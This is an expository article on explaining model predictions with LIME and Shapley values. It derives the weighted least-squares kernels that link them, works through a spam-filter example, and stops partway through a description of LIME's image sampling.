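# LIME and Shapley values: when a sampled linear surrogate matches exact attributions and when it diverges

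## What LIME and Shapley values each compute

LIME and Shapley values are two methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each gives every part of the input a number, its attribution, which measures how far that part pushed the model's output up or down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) with the example of a model that predicts whether a patient has flu. In the explanation, "sneeze" and "headache" count towards flu and "no fatigue" counts against it, and a doctor can check this list against medical knowledge. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Machine-learning researchers later adapted them by treating input features as the members.

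Both methods can treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works for a random forest or a neural network.

### Masks, removal and the value function

A feature here is any unit of the input that a person wants to see credited, even if the model computes with different units. It is usually a word in text, a superpixel (a connected patch of similar pixels) in an image, or a column such as age in a table. With $d$ features, a mask is a vector of $d$ ones and zeros, $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_d)$, where 1 keeps a feature at its value in the explained input and 0 removes it. A mask can also be written as the set $S$ of kept features, which game theorists call a coalition.

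Most models need a complete input, so removing a feature, such as a patient's age, means replacing its value, and people disagree about what to use instead. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reviewed 26 explanation methods in *Explaining by Removing* and found fourteen kinds of removal rule. LIME for images replaces a removed superpixel with grey. Other methods substitute zero, use values from other rows of the data set, or average over the values that the removed features tend to take alongside the kept ones.

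Once somebody has picked a rule, every mask has a definite output. The value function $v(S)$ is that output when only the features in $S$ are kept. In the simplest version a fixed reference input $r$ supplies the replacements:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input being explained, and $\bar S$ is the set of removed features. The value $v$ equals the prediction $f(x)$ when all features are kept and $f(r)$ when none are. If a rule draws replacements at random, $v$ is the average output over the draws.

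Suppose a spam filter scores a message on four words, and its outputs on masked messages follow

$$v = 7z_1 + 24z_2z_3z_4.$$

Word 1 adds 7 points whatever else the message contains. Words 2, 3 and 4 form a phrase that adds 24 points if all three are present and nothing otherwise. Of the sixteen masks, seven score 0, seven score 7, one scores 24, and the one that keeps the full message scores 31.

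### The Shapley value

The full message scores 31 and the empty one 0, which leaves 31 points to divide. Word 1 has an obvious claim to 7 of them. The other 24 are harder, because the score falls by 24 when any one word of the phrase goes missing, so each of the three could claim the lot. (Crediting features in this way is the leave-one-out rule, and here the three claims alone come to 72.)

Shapley's way out is to let the features arrive one at a time in random order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined a player's value as the rise in $v$ at the moment the player joins, averaged over all orders with equal probability. Grouping together the orders in which the same set $S$ precedes feature $i$ turns this into a formula:

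$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and the bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of the $d!$ feature orders in which the features in $S$ come before $i$ and the rest come after. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it. With four features, the fraction is 1/4 when $S$ is empty, 1/12 when it has one or two features, and 1/4 when it has three.

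For word 1, the bracket equals 7 for every $S$ and the weights sum to 1, so $\phi_1 = 7$.

| Words already present | Weight | Score before | Score after adding word 2 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/12 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 1/12 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 1, 4 | 1/12 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 3, 4 | 1/12 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1/4 | 7 | 31 | 24 |

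Only the last two rows contribute, so $\phi_2 = 24/12 + 24/4 = 2 + 6 = 8$. Words 3 and 4 have the same role as word 2, so they also get 8. The four values are 7, 8, 8 and 8, which add up to 31. We can check $\phi_2$ using arrival orders. Word 2 adds the 24 points exactly when it arrives after words 3 and 4, which happens in a third of the arrival orders, so its average contribution is $24/3 = 8$.

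Why this average and not some other? Counting every set $S$ equally, for instance, gives the Banzhaf value, which looks just as natural. The usual defence of Shapley's weights is a list of four axioms. Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to the output with all features minus the output with none. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that contribute equally to every set. The null player axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the output. Linearity requires that when one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs, and that scaling $v$ scales the attributions with it. Exactly one rule satisfies all four. (The 1953 list had three axioms, as Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, records. One of them did the work of both efficiency and null player: if only the members of a set $T$ ever affect $v$, they share $v(T)$ among themselves.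 Apply that to everyone except one idle player and nothing remains for the idler.)

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sketch why no other rule satisfies the axioms, and their argument also solves the spam example without the formula. Any value function that starts from zero can be written in exactly one way as a sum of pieces, each of which contributes a fixed amount when every member of some set $T$ is present and nothing otherwise. Within a piece, the null player axiom gives zero to features outside $T$, and symmetry and efficiency together require the members of $T$ to share the amount equally. By linearity, each feature's attribution is the sum of its shares across the pieces. Word 1 therefore gets all 7 from the piece $7z_1$, and words 2, 3 and 4 each get 8 from the piece $24z_2z_3z_4$.

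This still leaves $v$ to be chosen, and how it treats removed features can change the attributions for the same model and prediction. Sarpong and Commey take the model $f = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). If removed features become 0, the output is 0 unless both features are kept, and each feature gets a Shapley value of 1/2. If removed features instead take their values from the reference (1, 0), feature 1 has the same value whether it is kept or removed, so it gets 0 and feature 2 gets 1.

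### Interactions

The all-or-nothing pieces with two or more members are the interactions: parts of the output that appear only when several features are present together. The number of features involved is the order of the interaction. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, give the standard recipe for extracting them, which adds and subtracts the outputs of all the subsets:

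$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

For words 2, 3 and 4, this is 24 for the complete phrase, minus 0 for each of the three pairs, plus 0 for each single word, minus 0 for the empty message, which leaves 24. Every pair of words gives zero. The spam score therefore contains one interaction of order three and none of order two, so a method that tested only pairs of features, starting from the empty message, would detect no interaction.

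In these terms, the Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the sum of $m(B)/|B|$ over all sets $B$ that contain $i$. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) uses this form. Each piece $m(B)$ is divided equally among the members of $B$, so a piece of 24 shared by three members gives each $24/3 = 8$.

Interactions can also be negative, typically when features duplicate one another, as two words that trigger a spam filter equally well would. In one of Shapley's 1967 examples, each trader holds one glove and a matched pair sells for a dollar. With one right glove and two left ones, each left glove makes a pair with the right, giving two interactions of +1. The second left glove adds nothing once the first is there, so the three-way interaction is −1. The owner of the right glove gets $1/2 + 1/2 - 1/3 = 2/3$, and each owner of a left glove gets $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$, which matches Shapley's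 table.

Because of the equal split, a filter with no phrase, $7z_1 + 8z_2 + 8z_3 + 8z_4$, has exactly the same Shapley values as the original. But deleting word 2 from the full message lowers the score by 8 points under that filter and by 24 under the original. You can't tell the two filters apart from a list of single-feature attributions, which is why Muschalik and colleagues compute interactions as well.

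### The cost of exact values

The formula uses the output for each of the $2^d$ possible masks. Every output has a nonzero weight, so changing any one of them changes the attributions. Without knowledge of the model's internals, you can't skip any. Four features need 16 outputs and twenty need about a million. Sarpong and Commey call exact evaluation "generally infeasible" beyond that. If the replacement rule averages over 100 background rows, each output takes 100 model calls.

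*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, cites a 1994 result of Deng and Papadimitriou that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm whose running time stays manageable in all cases as $d$ grows. Knowing the model's structure can greatly reduce the work. For a molecule of 30 atoms, with the atoms as features, brute force takes $2^{30}$ model calls, about a billion, while Muschalik and colleagues needed 7,693 because a graph neural network passes information only between nearby atoms. Without such knowledge, anything beyond a small number of features requires estimation, according to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026).

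### What LIME does instead

LIME starts from a sample. It draws masks at random, turns each one into a full input with the replacement rule, and queries the black box on it. It then gives each mask a weight, from a function known as the kernel, that is larger the closer the masked input is to the original. Finally it fits a linear surrogate

$$g(z) = b_0 + b_1z_1 + \cdots + b_dz_d$$

to the outputs by weighted least squares, that is, by making the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible. The coefficients $b_1, \ldots, b_d$ are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of nonzero coefficients, so that a person can read the result.

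This procedure does not use fair division, but its output has the same form as Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017) pointed out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that Shapley values also define a linear function of the mask, with $b_0$ equal to the model's output when every feature is removed. For the spam filter, that function is $7z_1 + 8z_2 + 8z_3 + 8z_4$, and we can evaluate how good a surrogate it is.

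The Shapley surrogate is not very accurate if all sixteen masks count equally. It is exact on four masks, including the full message and the empty one, but it is 8 points too high on the six masks with one word of the phrase present and 16 too high on the six with two. Its squared errors total 1,920. The cruder surrogate $7z_1$, which ignores the phrase, has a total of 1,152, because it is exact on fourteen masks and off by 24 on the other two. However, one of those two is the full message, which is the input being explained. If the full message counts three times, the crude surrogate's total rises to 2,304, while the Shapley surrogate's total stays at 1,920.

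No linear function fits all sixteen masks exactly, because each word of the phrase adds nothing alone but the three together add 24. The weights determine how the errors are distributed across the masks.

### Where a gap can come from

If LIME and a Shapley calculation use the same replacement rule, they query the same masked inputs, so any difference between their answers must come from how they process the outputs. Lundberg and Lee concluded that whether LIME's fit returns the Shapley values depends on the error measure, the kernel and the complexity penalty, and that it does not return them with LIME's own choices, which they describe as heuristic.

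In practice the value function often differs too. LIME for tabular data replaces a removed feature with a value that depends on the original (a discrete feature, for example, always changes to a different value), and Covert and colleagues argue that such a rule does not fully remove the feature. The output scale also matters. Ribeiro and colleagues explain a class probability, while Sarpong and Commey explain the raw score before the model converts it into a probability, and a model can be additive on one scale but have many interactions on the other. Capping the number of features in the surrogate sets some attributions to zero even where the Shapley value is nonzero. LIME also uses a finite sample of masks, so two runs on the same input can give different attributions.

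In theory, we can remove all of these except the weights by fixing one value function, dropping the cap and the penalty, and including all $2^d$ masks in the fit. The remaining question is about weighted least squares, and game theorists had worked on it well before LIME existed.

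## 1988 to 2011: which weights make a linear fit return Shapley values

Game theorists came to weighted linear fits through the problem of dividing money. A proposed division $b_1, \ldots, b_d$ gives a coalition $S$ the sum of its members' payments. If $S$ could have earned $v(S)$ on its own, its excess is $v(S)$ minus that sum, and game theorists treat this excess as a measure of the coalition's dissatisfaction. In statistics, the excess is a residual, so finding the division that minimizes the weighted sum of squared excesses means fitting a linear surrogate by weighted least squares, usually with the constraint that the payments add up to $v(N)$.

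Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau solved this problem in 1988 for positive weights that depend only on coalition size, and showed that one choice of weights returns the Shapley value. Faigle and Grabisch (2016) give this history in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*; *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games* traces a solution of the weighted problem to work by Keane in 1968. In *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992), Hammer and Holzman looked for the linear function closest to an arbitrary function of zeros and ones, counting every mask equally and leaving the total unconstrained. They found that its coefficients are the Banzhaf values. Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo (1998), in *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games*, then treated the constrained solutions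 for all size-based weights as one family.

All of these results follow from one short calculation.

### The size-share formula

Let $m_t$ be the weight of a mask that keeps $t$ features. (The subscript is a size, which sets it apart from the interaction $m(S)$.) The fit minimises

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} m_{|S|}\, e(S)^2, \qquad e(S) = v(S) - b_0 - \sum_{k \in S} b_k .$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero. The coefficient $b_i$ affects only the masks that keep feature $i$, so its condition is

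$$\sum_{S \ni i} m_{|S|}\, e(S) = 0 .$$

There is one such condition for each feature and one for the intercept, and together they are the normal equations. Now subtract the equation for feature $j$ from the equation for feature $i$. Any mask that keeps both features appears in both equations and cancels. The remaining masks come in pairs, $S \cup \{i\}$ and $S \cup \{j\}$, where $S$ contains neither feature. The two masks in a pair have the same size, hence the same weight, and they share the intercept and all the coefficients of $S$, so

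$$e(S \cup \{i\}) - e(S \cup \{j\}) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) - (b_i - b_j).$$

The weighted sum of these differences over all $S$ must be zero, which we can solve for $b_i - b_j$. There are $\binom{d-2}{t-1}$ pairs in which the masks have size $t$. With $D_t(i,j)$ as the plain average of $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})$ over those pairs, the result is

$$b_i - b_j = \sum_{t=1}^{d-1} q_t\, D_t(i,j), \qquad q_t = \frac{\binom{d-2}{t-1}\, m_t}{\sum_{u=1}^{d-1} \binom{d-2}{u-1}\, m_u}.$$

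So the gap between two features $i$ and $j$ is an average, over masks that keep $j$ but not $i$, of the change in the output when the two are swapped. The kernel affects only the share $q_t$ of the average that comes from masks of each size. The weights of the empty and full masks, $m_0$ and $m_d$, have no effect because neither mask allows a swap.

In the spam filter $v = 7z_1 + 24z_2z_3z_4$, compare word 1 with word 2. With no other word present, swapping word 2 for word 1 raises the score from 0 to 7. With one of words 3 and 4 present it again raises the score from 0 to 7. With both present the score falls from 24 to 7. The averages are $D_1 = 7$, $D_2 = 7$ and $D_3 = -17$, and since the shares sum to 1,

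$$b_1 - b_2 = 7q_1 + 7q_2 - 17q_3 = 7 - 24q_3 .$$

Word 1 outranks the phrase words if $q_3$ is below 7/24, about 0.29, and ranks below them if it is higher.

### Solving for the Shapley kernel

Shapley values have size shares too. Let $w_s = s!\,(d-s-1)!/d!$ be the weight that Shapley's formula gives to a marginal contribution to a set of size $s$. For each $S$ without $i$ and $j$, the value $\phi_i$ includes the rise when $i$ joins $S$, with weight $w_s$, and the rise when $i$ joins $S \cup \{j\}$, with weight $w_{s+1}$. The value $\phi_j$ has the same two terms with the features exchanged. On subtraction, $v(S)$ and $v(S \cup \{i,j\})$ cancel, leaving

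$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} (w_s + w_{s+1})\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr].$$

The combined weight simplifies to

$$w_s + w_{s+1} = \frac{s!\,(d-s-2)!}{(d-1)!} = \frac{1}{(d-1)\binom{d-2}{s}} .$$

There are $\binom{d-2}{s}$ sets of size $s$, so each size has a total share of $1/(d-1)$. Shapley differences are the case in which all sizes have equal shares. For the spam filter, each share is 1/3 and the gap is $7 - 24/3 = -1$, which matches the difference between the values 7 and 8.

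To get equal shares from a fit, $\binom{d-2}{t-1} m_t$ must be the same for every $t$. Up to a constant factor there is one solution:

$$m_t \propto \frac{1}{\binom{d-2}{t-1}} \propto \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{t}\, t\,(d-t)} .$$

The expression on the right is the form of the Shapley kernel used in machine-learning papers, including *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021). The two expressions are proportional because $\binom{d}{t}\,t\,(d-t) = d(d-1)\binom{d-2}{t-1}$.

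No other size-based weighting gives Shapley differences for every value function. Let $v$ be 1 on the masks of one size $t$ that keep feature $i$, and 0 everywhere else. Then $b_i - b_j$ is $q_t$, while $\phi_i - \phi_j$ is $1/(d-1)$. So if any share $q_t$ differs from $1/(d-1)$, the fit gives the wrong difference for some $v$.

With four features, the weights are in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1 for masks that keep one, two and three features. With ten features, a mask that keeps five gets 1/70 of the weight of a mask that keeps one or nine. The kernel is U-shaped because there are so many middle-sized masks that each needs little weight for its size to get an equal share. LIME's kernel instead gives the smallest masks the least weight.

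(Anyone who looks up the formula should know that Faigle and Grabisch print the weight as $\binom{n-2}{s-1}$ and not its reciprocal. With four features that would give shares of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and word 1 would come out 3 points above word 2 when it should be 1 point below.)

### What the efficiency constraint changes

The derivation so far places no condition on the sum of the coefficients. Suppose we now require $b_1 + \cdots + b_d = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Lagrange's method for minimising under this constraint replaces the zero on the right of each feature's normal equation with an unknown constant $\lambda$. Because $\lambda$ is the same for every feature, it cancels when we subtract one equation from another, so the differences $b_i - b_j$ do not change. The constraint therefore only shifts all the coefficients by the same amount to give the required sum.

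Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues, in *Individual weighted excess and least square values*, give the constrained equations a reading in terms of fairness. Add up the weighted excesses of all the coalitions a player belongs to, and call the sum that player's dissatisfaction. The least-squares division is the efficient one that makes all the players equally dissatisfied. They also write the solution as an equal share of the total plus a correction for how each player compares with the others:

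$$b_i = \frac{v(N) - v(\emptyset)}{d} + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j \neq i} (b_i - b_j),$$

where the gaps on the right come from the size-share formula.

Hiraki, Ishihara and Shino (2024), in *Alternative Methods to SHAP Derived from Properties of Kernels*, brought the general constrained formula into the explanation literature in a form that is easier to compute. Scale the weights so that $\binom{d-2}{t-1} m_t$ sums to 1 over the sizes from 1 to $d-1$, and give each feature a raw score, the weighted sum of the outputs of all masks that keep it, leaving out the full mask:

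$$A_i = \sum_{S \ni i,\; S \neq N} m_{|S|}\, v(S), \qquad b_i = A_i + \frac{1}{d}\Bigl[v(N) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{k} A_k\Bigr].$$

For the spam filter, the scaled Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. Word 1 has a raw score of about 12.83, and each phrase word has about 13.83. These scores sum to 54.33, which is 23.33 more than the 31 points available. Subtracting a quarter of the excess, 5.83, from each score leaves 7 for word 1 and 8 for each of the three phrase words.

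The Shapley kernel has the constraint built in because its denominator is zero at $t = 0$ and $t = d$, which gives the empty and full masks infinite weight. As Covert and Lee explain, this in effect forces the surrogate to match the model on both masks, which fixes $b_0$ at $v(\emptyset)$ and the sum of the coefficients at $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

Without a constraint, the sum of the coefficients depends on the weights. Adding the normal equations of all the features shows that this sum is $d$ times the slope of a straight line fitted to the average output at each mask size, with each size weighted by the combined weight of its masks. If the averages do not lie on a line, the sum need not equal $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. For the spam filter, the averages are 0, 1.75, 3.5, 11.25 and 31 as the number of words goes from zero to four, so they curve sharply upwards. With every mask weighted equally,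 the line has a slope of 6.25, and the coefficients add up to 25 instead of 31.

### Equal weights and the Banzhaf value

Hammer and Holzman's fit uses those equal weights, and its coefficients for the spam filter are 7, 6, 6 and 6. The size shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, because there are twice as many swaps between masks of size two. Since $q_3 = 1/4$ is below the threshold of 7/24, word 1 now comes first.

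The surrogate is $-6 + 7z_1 + 6z_2 + 6z_3 + 6z_4$. Its squared errors over the sixteen masks total 576, the lowest total any linear function can reach when all masks are weighted equally. The Shapley surrogate's total is 1,920. But the equal-weight surrogate predicts 19 for the full message instead of 31.

A linear fit that weights every mask equally returns Banzhaf values. With equal weights, whether a mask keeps feature $i$ is unrelated to which other features it keeps, so the regression can estimate each coefficient separately. The coefficient $b_i$ is then the average output with feature $i$ kept minus the average with it removed. This difference equals the feature's average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other features, which is its Banzhaf value.

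Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2011, extended this to biased coins. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability $p$, and each mask's weight is its probability,

$$m_t = p^t (1-p)^{d-t}.$$

The features are still independent, so $b_i$ is still an average marginal contribution, now over random subsets that include each of the other features with probability $p$. If a piece of the output needs $k$ features, each of them receives a fraction $p^{k-1}$ of its size, because that is the probability that the subset contains the other $k-1$. The Shapley value gives each of them a fraction $1/k$.

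Each phrase word in the spam filter therefore gets $24p^2$, and word 1 always gets 7. The phrase words rank above word 1 once $p$ exceeds about 0.54. They get 6 each at $p = 0.5$ and 7.26 each at $p = 0.55$.

Marichal and Mathonet also allow the probabilities to differ between features. Word 2 then gets $24p_3p_4$, which does not involve its own probability, and three words with identical roles can get three different attributions. Marichal and Mathonet derive the fraction of the output's variance that such a fit explains. For the spam filter with a fair coin, the fit explains 52%, so no linear surrogate can explain nearly half of the variation across masks.

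Shapley values are the average of these fits over all $p$ from 0 to 1, because $\int_0^1 p^{k-1}\,dp = 1/k$. For a phrase word, the average is $\int_0^1 24p^2\,dp = 8$. The size shares lead to the same result. At a given $p$, they are the binomial probabilities that $t-1$ of the $d-2$ other features are present, and averaging them over $p$ makes every size equally likely.

Drawing a new $p$ for each mask, pooling the masks and fitting a single surrogate does not return Shapley values. Pooling gives size shares proportional to $t(d-t)$, which with four features are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the gap between words 1 and 2 is $-0.2$ instead of the Shapley gap of $-1$. A swap needs a mask that keeps one of the two features and removes the other. Such masks are rare when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so those values of $p$ have little influence on the pooled fit, although they count fully when we average separate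 fits. Multiplying each mask's weight by $1/(p(1-p))$, for the $p$ that produced it, corrects this imbalance and makes the pooled weights exactly the Shapley kernel.

### Leave-one-out and other kernels

As $p$ approaches 1, nearly all the weight goes to the full mask and the masks with a single feature removed. A fit to those $d+1$ masks alone has $d+1$ coefficients to choose, so it matches all of them exactly, and

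$$b_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

This is leave-one-out, which gives the spam filter's words coefficients of 7, 24, 24 and 24, with an intercept of $-48$. The surrogate matches the filter exactly near the full message but predicts a score of $-48$ for an empty one. At the other extreme, a fit to the empty mask and the single-word masks gives 7, 0, 0 and 0, because no word in the phrase changes the score on its own.

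The kernels can be compared on equal terms by imposing the efficiency constraint on all of them. Hiraki and colleagues work out several, including two of their own that rise with the number of features kept, as LIME's kernel is meant to. One grows in proportion to $t$ and the other doubles with each feature. Applied to the spam filter, with the total fixed at 31, they give:

| Weight of a mask of size $t$ | $q_1, q_2, q_3$ | Word 1 | Words 2, 3 and 4, each |
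|---|---|---|---|
| only $t = 1$ | 1, 0, 0 | 13 | 6 |
| equal | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Shapley kernel | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7 | 8 |
| proportional to $t$ | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 6.25 | 8.25 |
| doubling with each feature | 1/9, 4/9, 4/9 | 5 | 8.67 |
| only $t = d-1$ | 0, 0, 1 | −5 | 12 |

Word 1 adds 7 points to every message it appears in, but its attribution is 7 in only one row. In the last row it is negative, because the leave-one-out values total 79 points and the constraint subtracts 12 from each of them, including word 1's, which was already accurate.

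If the term $7z_1$ is removed from the filter, word 1 has no effect, and its attribution falls by exactly 7 in every row. It then gets 1.5 points under equal weights, $-2$ under the doubling kernel, and 0 under Shapley's. The constrained fits all satisfy the other three axioms, so only Shapley's can also satisfy the null player axiom. Hiraki and colleagues describe their rising kernels as more reasonable than Shapley's because they respect locality. However, these kernels give credit or blame to irrelevant features, and the note does not test on real data how much that matters.

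Other members of the family can be sensible ways to divide money. Zhang and colleagues consider an estate of 80 and three creditors who claim 30, 40 and 60. A coalition's value is whatever remains after everyone else's claim has been paid in full. Equal weights on single creditors and pairs produce payments of 18.3, 23.3 and 38.3, which is the average result of paying claims in random order of arrival until the money runs out. Putting all the weight on pairs produces payments of 13.3, 23.3 and 43.3, so each creditor loses the same amount, 16.7. Both are established bankruptcy rules. The efficiency constraint is natural here because there is exactly 80 to pay out. It is also natural to choose weights that reflect which coalitions are likely to form.

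### When the weights make no difference

If $v$ is additive, with no interactions between features, every weighting gives the same coefficients. The surrogate can match $v$ on every mask, so the squared error is zero under any weights and each coefficient is that feature's own contribution. These contributions are the Shapley values, and they satisfy the efficiency constraint automatically.

Some weights do not give the constrained problem a unique solution, as Faigle and Grabisch point out, although Ruiz and colleagues had stated that any weights do. For example, if only the empty and full masks have weight, any coefficients with the right sum fit equally well. For size-based weights and a fixed total, the solution is unique if the denominator of $q_t$ is positive, even if some weights are negative.

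Pairwise interactions leave more room for disagreement, but not much. Suppose $v$ contains single-feature contributions $c_i$ and pair interactions $c_{ik}$ and nothing of higher order. Swapping $j$ for $i$ next to a set $S$ changes the output by

$$c_i - c_j + \sum_{k \in S} (c_{ik} - c_{jk}).$$

An interaction between $i$ and $j$ themselves never appears, because no mask in a swap keeps both. Among the sets $S$ of size $t-1$, each other feature $k$ belongs to a fraction $(t-1)/(d-2)$ of them, so

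$$D_t(i,j) = c_i - c_j + \frac{t-1}{d-2} \sum_{k \neq i,j} (c_{ik} - c_{jk}).$$

This is a straight line in $t$, so its average depends only on the average of $t$. Two kernels with the same mean size $\sum_t q_t\, t$ therefore give the same gaps between features. For equal shares the mean is $d/2$. Any symmetric kernel, with $m_t = m_{d-t}$, also has a mean of $d/2$, so it returns Shapley differences whenever interactions stop at order two. With five or more features, some asymmetric kernels do too. If the empty and full masks also have equal weights, the unconstrained total is correct and the fit returns the Shapley values themselves. Marichal and Mathonet's shares confirm this for the fair coin, since $p^{k-1}$ and $1/k$ are both 1/2 at order two.

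If the spam filter's phrase has only two words, so that $v = 7z_1 + 24z_2z_3$, equal weights and the Shapley kernel both give 7, 12, 12 and 0. A kernel that favours large masks gives different values. With weights proportional to $t$, the mean mask size is 2.25 instead of 2, and the gap between words 2 and 1 grows from 5 points to 8. Masks near the full message are more likely to contain the rest of the phrase, so each word of the phrase looks more important. LIME's kernel also favours large masks.

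Three features are a special case in which a linear fit with symmetric weights gives the correct differences between Shapley values, even when all three features interact. Swapping one feature for another involves only masks of sizes one and two, and symmetric weights give those sizes equal shares. In Shapley's glove market, with one right glove and two left ones, the Banzhaf values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, each 1/12 above the Shapley value. An efficiency constraint would remove this 1/12 excess.

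From four features on, an interaction of order three can separate even symmetric kernels. For a piece that needs $k$ features including $i$ but not $j$, the fraction of swaps that complete it is

$$\frac{\binom{t-1}{k-1}}{\binom{d-2}{k-1}},$$

because the other $k-1$ members must all be in $S$. With $k = 3$ this is a quadratic in $t$, so the spread of the size shares matters as well as their mean. Equal weights concentrate the shares on middle-sized masks, more and more so as $d$ grows, while the Shapley kernel keeps them even. In the original spam filter the difference is between $q_3 = 1/4$ and $q_3 = 1/3$. The threshold of 7/24 lies between them, which is why two symmetric kernels, applied to the same sixteen outputs, disagree about the most important word.

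## 2016: how LIME samples, weights and fits

Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's weights to make the surrogate accurate near the explained input, not to achieve fair division, so the weights decrease with distance from that input. Their public code (marcotcr/lime) differs from the paper in several ways that change the attributions.

### The objective and the case for a local fit

The paper defines the explanation of an input $x$ as the simple model $g$ that minimises

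$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

$\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the model $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The simple model could be a decision tree, but the paper uses linear surrogates throughout. In the notation of masks, its loss and kernel are

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,[v(z) - g(z)]^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

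where the sum runs over the sampled masks, $D(z)$ is the distance from the original input and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. $\Omega$ enforces the cap on nonzero coefficients: it is infinite if there are more than $K$, and zero otherwise.

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that only a complete description of a model can be faithful to it everywhere, and that a complete description of a complex model is too long to read. LIME's explanation therefore only has to match the model's behaviour around the input being explained. Features that matter globally may be irrelevant there, and vice versa. They illustrate local fitting with a curved decision boundary, which a straight line can follow for a short stretch but not as a whole.

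You can zoom in on a smooth curve until it looks straight when the inputs are continuous, but not when they are masks, because even the nearest masks remove a whole word. Fitting to those masks alone is leave-one-out, which gives each word of the spam filter's phrase all 24 points. A wider kernel avoids this by including masks further from the input, so choosing the bandwidth means compromising between two kinds of error.

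The paper says that a model may be too nonlinear for any linear explanation to fit, even near the input. It suggests measuring the surrogate's fit on the sampled masks and showing the user the result. The code returns such a score, the share of the weighted variance that the surrogate explains.

### Does LIME find the features that matter?

To test this, Ribeiro and colleagues used models whose important features they knew. They took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and split each set into 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. They then trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words in any one review. Each explanation method named up to ten words per review, and they scored it by recall, the share of the words used by the model that the method found. With 15,000 masks per review, LIME's recall was above 90% for both models on both data sets.

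A greedy method that repeatedly deletes the most influential word until the prediction changes did much worse on the decision trees. Changing one word at a time often leaves a tree's output unchanged, so a method needs to vary several words together.

However, recall doesn't penalize a method for naming an irrelevant word, since the method can name ten words and there are at most ten to find. It also doesn't penalize getting the sizes or the order wrong. On the spam filter, Banzhaf values, Shapley values and leave-one-out would all have perfect recall, although their sizes differ widely.

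Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the sizes did count. They declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and labelled a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user guessed the label by removing the same features from the surrogate and checking whether its prediction changed. LIME had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for all four black-box models on both data sets. This is good evidence for using LIME to predict the effects of moderate deletions, which is what a local surrogate is for. The comparison did not include Shapley values.

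### Text

For a text with $d$ distinct words, the code draws a number uniformly from 1 to $d$, picks that many words at random, and deletes every occurrence of each. It does this 4,999 times and adds the unaltered text as the first row, which makes 5,000 masks.

The distance is the cosine distance between the mask and the all-ones mask. For a mask that keeps $t$ words it equals

$$D = 1 - \sqrt{t/d},$$

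which is 0 for the full text, about 0.29 with half the words gone, and 1 for the empty text. The code's kernel is the square root of $\exp(-D^2/\nu^2)$, or

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The paper's formula lacks the 2, so a bandwidth $\sigma$ in the paper corresponds to $\nu = \sigma/\sqrt{2}$ in the code.

The default width for text is 25, but the code first multiplies the cosine distance by 100, as Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. This is equivalent to a width of $\nu = 0.25$ on the original distances, which never exceed 1.

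### Images

The paper describes the same kind of sampling for images as for text, with a uniformly drawn number of features, and suggests ordinary straight-line (L2) distance. The image code uses neither. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out what it does:

1. An algorithm called quickshift divides the image into superpixels, often around a hundred.
2. For each mask, the code switches each superpixel on or off independently with probability 1/2.
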